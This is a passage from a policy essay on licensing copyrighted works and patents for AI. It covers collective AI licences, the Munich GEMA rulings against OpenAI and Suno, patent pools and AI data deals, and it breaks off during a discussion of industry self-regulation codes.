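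CISAC's *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence*, from the international federation of authors' societies, presents attribution as a way to trace each output back to the works behind it. But STIM calls the method "relatively new and untested", and licensees must submit analyses every month so that STIM can evaluate it. Where the results are unreliable, STIM will divide the money according to how the service used the works in training. The most direct way to check an estimate would be to retrain the model without a song and see what changed, but doing that for thousands of songs would cost far more than the royalties. STIM also deliberately limited the repertoire at launch, so the Songfox deal is closer to a trial than to a licence for all the music a large developer might want.

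### Licences for books and articles

In Britain the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) sells businesses, schools and public bodies licences to copy from books, journals and magazines. It developed an AI licence with the Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS), which represents over 4,500 publishers, and the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which represents about 130,000 authors. Serena Dederding, the CLA's general counsel, described the plan at a House of Lords hearing (Communications and Digital Committee, *AI and copyright*, 2025). The licence would cover training, fine-tuning and retrieval, in which a model looks up documents to answer a user's question. It would include only rights holders who opted in.

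The licence covers text only. Reema Selhi of DACS, a society for visual artists, explained at the hearing why it had not joined. The same picture might appear on a book cover, inside a book and in someone's photograph of a gallery wall. Unless developers disclose where they got an image, DACS cannot tell which licence should have covered it. Publishers in Britain received their invitation to opt in during March 2026, according to the Australian society Copyright Agency (2026).

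The American Copyright Clearance Center (CCC) added AI rights to the annual licence that companies buy so that their staff can copy and share articles, and it created a separate AI Systems Training License for developers whose systems serve outside customers. The difference matters when counting buyers, because a society can add AI rights to a licence that its customers already hold. Finland's Kopiosto did this on 1 January 2026. Kopiosto's *Frequently asked questions about the AI extension* explains that companies and public bodies with a valid copying licence got the new rights automatically. Many organisations may therefore hold a collective AI licence without having decided to buy one, and they may use it for little more than putting a report into a chatbot.

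There is much less evidence of sales to companies that train generative models. CISAC's announcement names Songfox as the first company to use STIM's licence. GEMA's description of its tariff and Copyright Agency's account of the British and American schemes name no buyers. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* quotes a 2025 questionnaire by the Council of the EU, which found that such licensing by collecting societies "remains rare in the EU".

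Ed Newton-Rex, who runs Fairly Trained, a campaign group for creators, told the Lords that fear of a lawsuit is often the incentive to take a licence. He saw the most demand for licences in music, which he attributed partly to the record labels' reputation for suing. He had worked in AI for more than ten years, including at the developer Stability AI, where he helped license 800,000 songs for a share of revenue. But he also campaigns for licensing, so he has reason to blame unwilling developers rather than high prices.

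### GEMA v. OpenAI

GEMA won its first judgment in November 2025, against OpenAI in the Munich Regional Court, over the lyrics of nine German songs. OpenAI did not dispute that the models behind ChatGPT had been trained on the lyrics. GEMA's lawyers switched off web search and typed simple requests, such as for the chorus of a song. Andres Guadamuz, a legal scholar who writes the blog TechnoLlama, found the results "decidedly underwhelming". The model reproduced 25 consecutive words of one song and just over 70 of another, while some extracts had only 15 words and contained errors. The law firm MME (2026) instead says that the model reproduced entire lyrics almost word for word.

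The court inferred from the matches that the models had memorised the lyrics, meaning that they contained the words in a form a user could recover. It treated this as copying under German law, even though the lyrics were not stored in a readable file inside the model. It also held OpenAI, not the user, responsible for the output.

The judgment was more favourable to developers on training than the headlines suggested. The court thought language models generally fall within the text-and-data-mining exception. That exception covers the copies a developer makes to prepare and analyse a training set but, in the court's view, not songs that remain in the finished model. Guadamuz welcomed this distinction but objected to the court's further reasoning that a developer might lose the exception if it could not prevent memorisation. He thought the court had treated memorisation as inevitable when it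 happens only some of the time.

GEMA won an injunction and disclosure of information, but the court left the amount of damages for later. OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court. In the meantime, a developer can respond to the ruling without paying GEMA's tariff. Conventus Law's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court* lists output filters and retraining alongside licensing as ways to prevent further infringement. After the judgment, Guadamuz asked ChatGPT for one of the songs, and it refused.

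### GEMA v. Suno

GEMA's case against Suno concerned melodies, harmonies and rhythms, which are harder to filter than words. GEMA chose six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", that Suno admitted using to train its v3.5 and v4 models. Suno had taken the recordings from YouTube by bypassing a technical lock against downloading. GEMA prompted Suno with each song's title, its lyrics and a musical style, but no instructions about the melody. It entered each prompt between four and 176 times, depending on the song.

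On 31 July 2026 the court found that the six songs were present in the models on German servers and recognisable in the output. It read the exception as it had in the OpenAI case. Morrison Foerster reports that the court also denied Suno the exception because Suno had bypassed YouTube's lock and so had no lawful access to the works. The court rejected Suno's argument that complying with the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act was enough.

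Suno blamed GEMA's repeated prompting for the resemblance. The court answered that repeating an open-ended prompt does not specify which melody the model should produce. But GEMA did lose one claim because of the 176 attempts. According to SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026), the court dismissed the claim that Suno had made the songs "available to the public", because users could not reliably get them at a time of their choosing. GEMA won on a broader right of public communication instead. Morrison Foerster expects any appeal to focus partly on how the court treated the prompts.

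The court was also the first European court to rule on Suno's training in the United States. It could do so because a German rule lets collecting societies bring related claims against one infringer before a single court. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* notes that publishers and labels do not have the same privilege. Joining a society can thus give songwriters access to a court they could not use alone, as well as save them the cost of negotiating.

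The German judges applied American law to the American copying and found that all four fair-use factors counted against Suno. They distinguished two US cases, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which the output had not been shown to closely resemble the plaintiffs' works. The way Suno had obtained the recordings also counted against it. GEMA concluded that even US copyright law requires AI providers to obtain its licences, but the judgment is much narrower. It concerns six songs that a model could play back, and American judges need not follow a Munich court's reading of their law.

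The court ordered Suno to stop using the six songs for training, even in the United States, and to disclose information about its use of them since 1 July 2023. It declared Suno liable for damages but did not set an amount. It also refused to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, saying existing case law had already answered the relevant questions. In a statement quoted by iMusician, Suno said the ruling rested on "a fundamental mischaracterization" of its technology.

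In both cases the judges decided that copying particular songs without permission was unlawful, which strengthens GEMA's position in any negotiation, but they did not decide what permission should cost or approve GEMA's 30 per cent. The rulings also leave open the possibility that a developer owes GEMA nothing if it obtains its music lawfully and stops its model from memorising songs. That depends largely on whether GEMA has validly reserved its members' works. In the OpenAI case the court accepted the reservation that GEMA had published on its website.

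### Few buyers and missing works

The shortage of known buyers suggests that societies have not yet settled the price, but it is weaker evidence that they never will. ASCAP also struggled to sell licences until the Supreme Court ruled for Herbert, and some developers today are waiting for the law to be settled too. Selhi said that DACS had contacted almost every company with an image generator, and that many wanted to see what the British government would decide about copyright before discussing a licence. An earlier DACS survey of 1,000 artists found that 84 per cent would license their work for AI if paid, so willing sellers do not seem to be scarce.

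ASCAP's experience in 1941 is less encouraging for GEMA. The networks paid less than the society wanted because they could fill their programmes with other music, and a developer can similarly train on another catalogue, as Suno did with its v6 model. The Munich judgment may therefore lead developers to exclude GEMA's songs instead of paying for them. That depends largely on how well a model performs without them. German pop fans will notice if a generator was trained without German pop, but a company selling background music for videos may not care.

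Even a developer willing to pay might not get the legal certainty it wants. *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* points out that small and independent creators often lack the time or knowledge to join a voluntary licence. If a developer trains on a million books and a collective licence covers 80 per cent of them, it still faces possible claims over the other 200,000. In *Bartz*, the AI company Anthropic settled claims over about 482,000 books for roughly $3,000 each. At that price, the 200,000 unlicensed books would cost $600 million. That settlement concerned pirated copies, so the figure exaggerates the risk for a careful developer, but it shows why a licence covering 80 per cent of the books may be worth much less than 80 per cent of what a complete one would be.

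Dederding replied that a voluntary licence should work alongside the direct deals that large publishers make. It gives authors without bargaining power a way into the market. This answers the complaint on behalf of small authors better than it does the developer's worry about missing works. Some countries fill those gaps with extended collective licences.

GEMA has also tried selling a smaller but more complete product. About a week before the Suno judgment, it launched PLAI, a dataset of around 178,000 sound files in more than 60 genres with the rights already cleared. A developer that licenses PLAI gets the recordings themselves, so it does not have to bypass any locks to obtain them. But streaming services offer more than 100 million tracks. PLAI could be enough for a specialised tool, though probably not for a service meant to imitate every style its users can name.

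*Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* raises the further problem of bargaining power. A large developer can go directly to the biggest publishers and record companies and leave the society with the less valuable works. The remedy after 1941 made this easier, since ASCAP's members had to remain free to deal directly. That freedom protects users from a monopoly price, but the most sought-after members may then leave the society out of their AI deals.

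### Where the money goes

A payment to a rights holder may never reach the person who wrote the work. Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, reports this concern about licences under the EU exception, where the right to charge often belongs to a publisher or label. The concern has already led to litigation in the United States, where the American Federation of Musicians sued Warner and Universal in June 2026. According to Bristows, the union alleges that the two companies made deals with AI music companies without paying or informing the musicians who had played on the recordings.

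The lawsuit concerns direct deals. A songwriter has more protection under a collecting society's published rules than under a confidential contract between a label and a developer. The rules state how the society divides its income, and writers belong to it in their own right. ASCAP, for instance, pays the writers' half of the royalties directly to them, so a publisher cannot keep it to recover an advance. The CLA passes money to authors, publishers and visual artists through the separate organisations that represent them. Societies can still distribute money badly, especially when nobody knows which works were used.

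The amounts may still be small. If GEMA collected €3 million from the service in the earlier example and divided it equally among 100,000 members, each would receive €30 before costs. GEMA would not divide it equally, and it hopes to collect from many services and from later uses of the generated songs. Its members would also have to share the money with foreign writers. Guadamuz doubts that lawsuits over short extracts will ever bring authors more than pennies. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) argues that even a well-functioning licensing market cannot cover most of the content in training sets and proposes a compulsory payment mechanism instead.

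### Charging for uses that may already be free

Viveca Still, a Finnish legal scholar and senior government adviser, raises a different objection in *Licensing works for AI* (2026). She asks whether Nordic societies comply with EU law when their licences include uses that a copyright exception already permits. The EU directive on collecting societies requires them to negotiate in good faith and charge reasonable fees, and Still questions whether selling permission for uses that don't need it is consistent with those duties. She accepts that the scope of the text-and-data-mining exception is uncertain for generative AI, and that developers clearly need permission to include protected works in a model's output.

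If a company pays €50,000 for an AI licence, and 40 per cent of the price is for analysing articles it was already entitled to analyse, it has spent €20,000 on permission it didn't need. It may not realise this, because a blanket licence has one price and the society has no reason to list what the customer could do without a licence. A cautious company might even prefer to pay, as insurance against a lawsuit, and its payment could later serve as evidence that a market for such licences exists.

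In feedback to the European Commission, the collecting society Kopiosto (2026) argued that text and data mining means analysing works for patterns and trends, and that training a generative model goes well beyond this. *Position on licensing of generative AI* (Nordic Collective Management Organisations, 2025) presents a similar argument from the Nordic music societies and calls for licences at the training, generation and output stages. Neither the Munich court nor Advocate General Szpunar has been receptive to this argument so far.

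A collecting society can properly charge commercial users for analysing works whose rights holders have reserved their rights, because the copyright exception for those users no longer covers such works. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the Danish music society Koda and the country's publishers' association advised their members to reserve their rights, and that many Danish rights holders have done so. This argument doesn't apply to unreserved works, or to scientific research by universities and similar bodies, which have a separate exception that rights holders cannot opt out of.

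According to *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, courts in Germany, the Netherlands and Hungary have reached different conclusions about what counts as a valid reservation. This makes it hard to say how much of each licence is affected. If a notice on a society's website is enough, as the Munich court held for GEMA, a society can reserve its whole repertoire with a few sentences. If the reservation must be machine-readable on every site where a work appears, many reservations will fail, and Still's objection will apply to much more of what the societies sell.

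### What would settle the price

The Court of Justice could remove some of this uncertainty in *Like Company*, but it may follow Szpunar's advice and decline to answer the questions about training. Its ruling on retrieval could still affect what societies can charge. Szpunar treats a chatbot's retrieval of a news article as an online use, and does not consider it clearly free under the press publishers' right. If the judges agree, a licence such as the CLA's may be worth more for the documents a model retrieves each day than for those it was trained on.

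The appeals in Munich will test whether memorisation is copying and whether GEMA's reservation is valid. If the developers win on both points, GEMA's tariff would have little legal force. If GEMA wins, how the court calculates damages against Suno may matter more than the rulings so far. German courts often set copyright damages at the licence fee that reasonable parties would have agreed. To apply that method to the infringement in Germany, the judges would have to price the use of six songs among the many in Suno's training data, and GEMA would have to defend its 30 per cent with evidence.

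A licence bought by a large developer that nobody is suing would support Merges's account better than a settlement does, particularly if the developer renewed it after learning how much the music was worth to its service. EU law already requires collecting societies to publish an annual report showing their income by type of use. Separate figures in those reports for AI training, AI output and payments to members would show whether developers are buying these licences and how much of the money songwriters receive.

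## Do shared licences shut newcomers out? Patent pools and data deals

Andrew Ferguson suspects that large AI companies want rules that protect them from challengers. AI licences offer little evidence on this so far, because few developers have bought one. Patent pools have a much longer record. American manufacturers have used them to share patents since the 1850s, and historians have counted the firms that entered an industry while a pool controlled its main patents.

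### How a pool works

MPEG-2, a standard for compressing digital video, made DVDs and high-definition television possible. By the time engineers finished it in 1994, many organisations held patents on parts of it. Those that had helped write the standard all promised to license their patents on reasonable terms, but the organisers feared that the combined royalties would be too high even if each one was reasonable. *Public Policy toward Patent Pools* (Lerner and Tirole, 2008) describes how a cable-industry research group and several patent owners put $3 million into a new company, MPEG LA, to license the patents together.

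An outside lawyer first checked that each patent was essential, meaning nobody could implement the standard without it. The US Justice Department insisted on this check because it did not want the pool to include two patents that did the same job, or a patent that a manufacturer could replace with an alternative from outside the pool. Any manufacturer could then license the whole package for $4 per decoder, the component that turns a compressed file back into pictures.

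MPEG LA divided royalties by counting patents. An owner with 10 of the pool's 100 patents received a tenth, however important its inventions were. This avoided arguments about the value of each patent, but every new patent reduced everyone else's share. The pool grew from 25 patent families (groups of patents on the same invention) to 118, while the royalty per decoder fell to $2.50, so each family's average share fell from 16 cents to about 2 cents, before costs.

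Pools also need a rule for members' later inventions. Under a grant-back, members must add their future essential patents to the pool free or at a low price. MPEG LA's licence covered such patents at no extra charge. Without a grant-back, a member could keep quiet about a patent, wait until manufacturers had built their factories, and then demand a high fee. But a member that must share its next invention cheaply has less reason to work on it.

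### When pooling lowers the price

Suppose manufacturers buy Q = 12 − P licences when the total royalty per product is P, and licensing costs the owners nothing. Two owners, A and B, each hold a patent that every product needs. If A charges a and B charges b, A earns

a × (12 − a − b)

which is highest when a = (12 − b)/2. B faces the same choice, so both charge 4. Manufacturers pay 8 in total and buy 4 licences, and each owner earns 16, for a total of 32. A pool instead chooses a single price to maximise P × (12 − P). It charges 6, sells 6 licences and earns 36. Manufacturers pay less, and the owners earn more.

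The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot explained this result in 1838. When A raises its price, B loses sales too, but A ignores B's loss. A pool takes both losses into account. Lerner and Tirole compare the manufacturer to a shipping company that must pay a series of toll collectors along the same river.

The result reverses if the patents are substitutes, meaning a manufacturer needs only one of them. If A charges 4, B can win every customer by charging slightly less, and the two keep undercutting each other until the price reaches 0. Manufacturers then take 12 licences. A pool would end this competition and charge 6, which would halve the number of licences and earn the owners 36 in total instead of nothing.

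Both pools charge 6, so an official cannot tell from the price which one is harmful. Patents are also hard to classify, because two that are both necessary for today's product may become alternatives for next year's. In *Efficient Patent Pools*, Lerner and Tirole (2004) proposed letting every member also license its own patents separately, a test that does not require officials to classify the patents.

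If A and B own substitutes and share the pool's income equally, each earns 18. While the pool charges 6, A could sell its own licence for 5, attract 7 buyers and earn 35, until B undercut it. The pool would soon collapse. If both patents are essential, a manufacturer that bought them separately would pay 8, so it would stay with the pool. The right to license separately therefore undermines a harmful pool of substitutes but not a useful pool of essential patents.

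Lerner and Tirole acknowledge that the test is less reliable when customers want different patents from the same pool, or when owners quietly avoid undercutting each other. Gallini (2015) adds that even a pool of essential patents can cause harm if its members have a stake in products that compete with those made under the licence. Such a member may welcome a high royalty because it drives customers to its own product. The test also does not prevent a pool from charging newcomers more than it charges its members.

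### Why an owner may stay out

A pool also has trouble keeping its members. Suppose five owners each have an essential patent, and demand is the same as before. If they price separately, each charges 2 and earns 4. If all five join a pool, it earns 36, or 7.2 for each member. But if one stays out, the pool and the outsider each charge manufacturers 4 and earn 16. The outsider keeps its 16, while the pool's four members must divide theirs.

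| Arrangement | Total royalty | Each pool member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pool | 10 | – | 4 |
| All five in the pool | 6 | 7.2 | – |
| One owner outside | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Two owners outside | 9 | 3 | 9 |

The holdout earns more than twice what it would get as a member, and the others gain nothing from forming a pool. Manufacturers still benefit, since they pay 8 instead of 10. But the four members have little reason to stay. A member that leaves raises its earnings from 4 to 9, and the remaining three would be better off dissolving the pool.

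Lucent, a telecommunications company, tried this strategy with MPEG-2. It had a large licensing department and believed two of its patents were among the most important in the standard, so it stayed out of the pool and planned to charge more than the pool would have paid it. According to Lerner and Tirole, manufacturers generally refused to pay Lucent more per patent than MPEG LA charged. Industry observers thought the pool's low rate had shaped beliefs about what any MPEG-2 patent was worth. In the model, the holdout gains because everyone knows its patent is essential and must buy it at any price. Real buyers can dispute a patent's value, and they can cite a pool's published price when they do.

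Owners can also split into rival pools, as they did with HEVC, a later video standard. MPEG LA opened a pool for it in 2014, HEVC Advance followed in 2015 and Velos Media in 2017, and some owners joined none of them. In the example, three pools that each hold essential patents would charge a total royalty of 9, much closer to the price with no pool than to the 6 that a single pool would charge. Amazon, Google, Netflix and other companies responded by developing AV1, a royalty-free alternative. HEVC Advance still attracts customers, and its administrator announced 15 new licensees and 12 renewals in a period up to late 2025, according to SpaceDaily. With several pools, a small manufacturer has to sign several contracts and pay several royalties, even if each pool treats every customer alike.

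### What happened to newcomers

The first important American pool, the Sewing Machine Combination of 1856, brought together the main patents on machines that sewed a lockstitch. The economic historians Ryan Lampe and Petra Moser found that newcomers turned to the alternative, the chain stitch, even though it was weaker and unravelled more easily. Between 1857 and 1867, 35 firms entered the industry with chain-stitch machines and 18 with lockstitch machines. After the pool dissolved in 1877, only one of 24 new firms chose the chain stitch.

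Merges (2015) accepted these figures but not the conclusion that the pool had harmed consumers. He pointed out that 53 firms entered during the pool and only 24 after it, and that the pool had largely failed to control prices. He also thought that some inventors would have avoided the lockstitch even without a pool, because its patents had survived litigation and any owner could have charged for them. The patent counts he reproduced give the following annual averages:

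| Period | Chain-stitch patents per year | Lockstitch patents per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1845–1856, before the pool | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 1857–1867, pool | 12.9 | 11.2 |
| 1868–1876, pool | 4.1 | 17.4 |
| 1877–1885, after the pool | 3.4 | 21.3 |

Merges is right that invention did not collapse. Lockstitch patents more than quadrupled after the pool began, but they overtook chain-stitch patents only after 1867, when the pool's patent on the lockstitch expired. His comparison of 53 entrants with 24 is weaker evidence, because a young industry usually attracts more new firms than a mature one. The newcomers' choice of machine is better evidence. The pool did not keep them out of the industry, but about two-thirds of those that entered while it controlled the lockstitch started with the inferior chain stitch.

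The pool's terms help to explain this. Lampe and Moser found that it reduced the cost of licensing nine essential patents, as Cournot's reasoning implies. But it charged members less than outsiders, and outsiders faced a greater risk of being sued. A newcomer could pay less than it would have by licensing each patent separately and still be at a disadvantage against a member such as Singer.

One pool may not be typical, so Lampe and Moser (2013), in *Patent Pools, Competition, and Innovation*, studied pools in 20 American industries. These pools date from the 1930s, when the government had relaxed antitrust enforcement to try to end the Depression. Patent examiners sort inventions into narrow technical classes. The study covered 75,396 applications between 1921 and 1948, in 433 classes that contained pooled patents and 828 closely related classes that did not. Lampe and Moser compared how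 the two groups changed after each pool formed, to account for booms and slumps affecting a whole industry.

Applications in a patent class fell by 14 per cent for each additional patent from that class in a pool. When Lampe and Moser gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited often, the fall was 11 per cent, so the pools discouraged more than just trivial inventions. The two groups of classes had followed similar trends before the pools formed.

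About 97 per cent of the patents came from firms outside the pools, and the decline in patenting remained when Lampe and Moser removed members' patents from the data. Almost all of the decline came from technologies in which the pool had combined the patents of competing firms. Lampe and Moser suggest that an outsider had to face the whole group in court, and that some members had agreed to divide markets. In the glass industry, the Hartford-Empire pool held more than 600 patents, and its machinery made 94 per cent of American glass containers. The pool set production quotas and stopped its licensees from adopting competing technology. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 1945.

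Patent applications are an imperfect measure of invention, and fewer applications do not necessarily mean fewer new firms. The larger limitation is that these pools formed when companies had little to fear from antitrust officials. That makes them a poor guide to a pool like MPEG-2, which the Justice Department reviewed in advance, but a better one to what companies may do with an antitrust exemption.

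Lampe and Moser report mixed results from studies of more recent industries. Kenneth Flamm found signs of more innovation after the pool for compact discs, but data on optical disk drives suggested a decline. Marco Ceccagnoli and colleagues found a modest rise in the number of firms entering parts of the open-source software industry after IBM and others pooled patents there. Developers could use these patents for free, so newcomers did not have to pay established competitors for permission to start.

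Newcomers fared comparatively well under the aircraft pool of 1917. As the United States entered the First World War, Wright-Martin and Curtiss held patents that other manufacturers could hardly avoid using. Congress had set aside money to buy the patents, by compulsion if necessary, and officials pressed the industry to settle. The manufacturers formed an association that let members use each other's patents for $200 per aircraft, most of which went to Wright-Martin and Curtiss. Other manufacturers could join on the same terms. But Floyd Vaughan, an economist whom Lampe and Moser quote, argued in 1956 that sharing every patent "took away each member's incentive for basic inventions". A pool can thus help new manufacturers start building aircraft while reducing the reward for designing better ones. The Justice Department had the pool dissolved in 1975.

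### A shared licence for AI patents

AI companies had no comparable arrangement until April 2026, according to ip fray's *IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic among founders of first-ever patent licensing group*. That month Anthropic, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and the biotechnology company Genentech launched the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL). Its members license each other's patents on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind services such as chatbots, and on the software needed to train and run them. CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026) says it is apparently the first patent pool for such models. Scherer's *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* (2026) says it is not a pool, because members pay a $25,000 annual fee and no royalties.

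Whether a shared licence shuts newcomers out depends more on its terms than on its label. A fee of $25,000 is trivial for anyone training a large model, and smaller companies can get a discount. A company with few patents gives up little else by joining. Scherer reports that the design software company Figma and the payments company Block both joined, though neither had been active in patenting the relevant technology. IBM holds about 60 per cent of the patents likely to qualify and Microsoft about 32 per cent, so a small member gets access to far more than it contributes.

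A young company with valuable patents faces a harder decision. About 41 per cent of Anthropic's patents would probably fall under the licence, compared with 4 per cent of IBM's. A start-up whose main asset is a patented training method would have to let Microsoft use it free for foundation models. In return, the other members could not sue it, but that protection is worth little if none of them was going to sue. It would get no protection from OpenAI, Alphabet, Nvidia or xAI, which were not members in April. *Microsoft’s Choi says AI needs new IP playbook* (Scherer, 2026) described SAIL as still seeking members at the end of May.

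SAIL's admissions policy may matter more than its fee. Linda Biel, who manages the organisation, told Scherer that it wanted to be very open and had not ruled out Chinese companies, but that she did not want to admit a company with "a history of not respecting IP rights". That standard is open to interpretation, and several founders compete with the companies it might exclude. For now, exclusion would do an AI developer little harm, because members could already sue it before SAIL existed. The harm would be much greater if most of the industry joined and members began suing outsiders.

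### Who buys training data

SAIL does not cover copyright, so its members still need permission for any songs, books or articles that the law does not let them use freely. Developers have mostly sought that permission one owner at a time. The British Film Institute counted 79 licensing deals for AI training worldwide between March 2023 and February 2025, according to Screen Global Production's *BFI outlines nine recommendations for UK screen sector in era of AI* (2025). Brown's *Platforms and Publishers* lists 100 deals between technology companies and news publishers alone by 19 February 2025, covering 704 news brands, but it includes revenue-sharing agreements as well as licences.

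The best-known buyers are among the richest companies in the industry. Open Data Labs' *Major AI Training Data Deals (2020–2025)* lists OpenAI as a customer of the Associated Press, the German publisher Axel Springer and News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*. It puts the News Corp deal at $250 million over five years. Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI licensed pictures or video from Shutterstock, whose finance chief said its deals with big technology companies were worth $25 million to $50 million each, according to Quartz (2026).

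The newsletter article *5 Takeaways from the AI Content Licensing Deals I'm Tracking*, from Media and the Machine, estimates the average deal at $24 million but cautions that the figure may be too high. That is 0.24 per cent of revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion but 48 per cent for one that takes in $50 million, and the smaller developer would probably need more than one deal. Wolters Kluwer concludes that individual deals are viable only for well-funded developers and have created a two-tier market.

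Sellers have had unequal access too. The Scholarly Kitchen (2024) reported that licensing deals for academic work had so far been unavailable to small and medium-sized publishers. A developer pays lawyers for each contract, whether it covers ten journals or a thousand, so it saves money by dealing with the largest owners first. According to Open Future, the biggest developers and the biggest rights holders are making deals that leave out everyone else.

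Small developers may still be able to buy data despite the high published prices. Companies are more likely to announce a $250 million contract than a $50,000 one, so the known deals are probably larger than the typical deal. A publisher can also sell the same archive many times. After selling it to OpenAI for millions, the publisher still gains from selling it to a start-up for much less, as long as the payment covers the cost of the contract. Marketplaces such as Human Native, which Screen Global Production mentions as a way for owners and developers to find each other, could reduce that cost.

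Some smaller developers have made deals with the largest rights owners. In October 2025 Universal Music licensed its recordings and songs to Udio, a music generator it had been suing, and the next day announced a partnership with Stability AI, which it had not sued. Manatt's *What UMG’s AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists* leaves open questions such as when artists will be paid. Without seeing the terms, outsiders cannot tell whether another start-up could get a similar licence, or whether Udio had to give Universal something that a stronger company would have refused.

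If US courts decide that training is fair use, a start-up will not need such a licence for works it obtains lawfully, and the large developers will have paid for something their rivals get free. If they decide it isn't, every newcomer will need permission from many owners, and the two-tier market will be a much more serious problem.

Fair use will help start-ups less with news. Developers increasingly pay for current articles that a chatbot can retrieve when it answers a question. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) counted 2 deals in 2023 for this kind of access or for crediting sources, 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, and projected 34 for 2026. A publisher can put today's articles behind a paywall and give access only to developers that pay, and a right to copy articles does not entitle a start-up to that access.

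### Would a common tariff help?

Supporters of collective licensing reply that a common tariff would let small developers in. A start-up could pay a percentage of its revenue instead of $24 million in advance, and it would not need a team of lawyers to negotiate because the price is already published. GEMA's tariff works this way, except that it also sets a minimum royalty.

Some challengers seem to agree. In 2026, Mistral, a French developer much smaller than OpenAI, called for a European levy on AI companies to pay for content. Open Future later developed its own proposal in consultation with Mistral and Black Forest Labs, a German maker of image generators, but takes sole responsibility for it. Under this proposal, companies would pay a percentage of their EU revenue from supplying models into a common fund, and could then train on publicly available works even if the owners had reserved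 their rights. No payment would be due for an open model until someone sold access to it.

Mistral's support is some evidence that a common charge need not favour incumbents. It is weaker evidence for a private tariff, because a levy would apply to every developer and remove the risk that an owner refuses, which a voluntary tariff cannot do. If the percentage is too high, a large company can subsidise an unprofitable service for longer than a start-up.

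### Which terms to look for

Exclusivity is the most obvious danger in data contracts. If a publisher promises its archive to a single developer, newcomers cannot license it at any price. A promise that no later customer will pay less is harder to notice and can have a similar effect. Suppose a publisher has sold its archive for $20 million with such a promise, and a start-up offers $200,000. The publisher cannot accept without refunding most of the first payment, so it turns the start-up away, even though both would otherwise have gained from the deal.

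The terms of AI licensing deals are usually secret. Simon (2024), in *We need clarity about the deals between AI companies and news publishers*, warned that a deal can be good for the parties without benefiting either industry, let alone society. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, keeps a long list of AI licences and describes the market as "robust and expanding" in *AI Licensing* (2025). But a list of completed deals leaves out developers that asked for a licence and did not get one.

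A competition authority could ask the largest publishers and record companies for every AI licence they had signed and every request they had refused, with the price and the buyer's revenue. If small developers paid a similar share of their revenue for similar data, the argument that the market has two tiers would be weak. The most useful records on SAIL would be its rejected applications and any patent suits that members bring against companies outside it. Researchers could also use Lampe and Moser's method to compare the number of new companies in fields where licences have become common, such as music generation, with the number in fields where developers still train without them.

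## Do companies keep the industry codes they sign?

A company that breaks an industry code usually risks only its reputation, whereas a manufacturer that breaks a patent licence can be sued by the patent's owner. If companies follow codes only when they want to, they are likely to keep the cheap promises and abandon the expensive ones. The chemical and nuclear industries both wrote codes after disasters, with very different results. AI developers have now signed several codes of their own.

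### What makes a promise checkable

Most industry codes follow a scandal or a threat of legislation, and each company decides how to carry out the agreed text. Whether anyone can detect a breach depends largely on how the code is worded.

If a developer promised to "invest in security", nobody could show that it had broken the promise, because almost any spending would satisfy it. Suppose the developer instead promised that a named firm would test by 30 June whether an intruder could steal its model, and that the developer would release nothing new until it passed. The date would prevent the company from always replying that it was still working on the problem, and the named firm would give outsiders more than the company's word. In the earlier formula, a clear act, a date and a verifier all raise the chance of detecting a breach (p), while a consequence, such as the halt on releases, raises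 what the company loses (S).

A promise that outsiders can check can still achieve little. For example, a company that promises to publish a safety policy by a certain date keeps that promise even if the policy is poor.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another, and the share who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as emergency planning and waste.

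The codes set procedures but no limits on pollution. For example, members had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes", a requirement a company could meet by using less paper in its offices. Each member assessed its own progress once a year and sent the results to the association. The association could expel persistent offenders, but in its first decade it expelled nobody for failing to meet the codes. One board member called the approach "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another for ignoring a collective agreement.

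The business scholars King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database of emissions that American factories must report. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, including three years before the programme began. The number of participating firms rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and they owned about a third of the facilities.

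King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Because large plants release more, they then estimated what a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit each year. If similar plants released 100 weighted pounds and one plant released 130, that plant was dirty for its type.

Companies that joined the programme were dirtier than comparable companies that did not, and King and Lenox found no evidence that joining made them improve faster. In their main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. A second analysis, which compared each firm only with itself over time, showed no significant difference. It relied on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so they were cautious about claiming that the programme had made members worse, though more confident that it had not helped.

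The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but after 1990 only the non-members sped up their cuts. King and Lenox suggest that campaigners and officials may have turned their attention to companies outside the programme, while membership protected poor performers by making all members look alike. A more innocent explanation they consider is that members may have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The study did not measure worker accidents or spills during transport, where members may have done better.

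By 2002 the industry had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a security programme that outside parties verified, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that a federal report had credited the research with directly helping to improve the programme. King and Lenox could do that research only because a law required every large chemical plant to report its emissions, whether or not its owner had signed the code.

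### INPO

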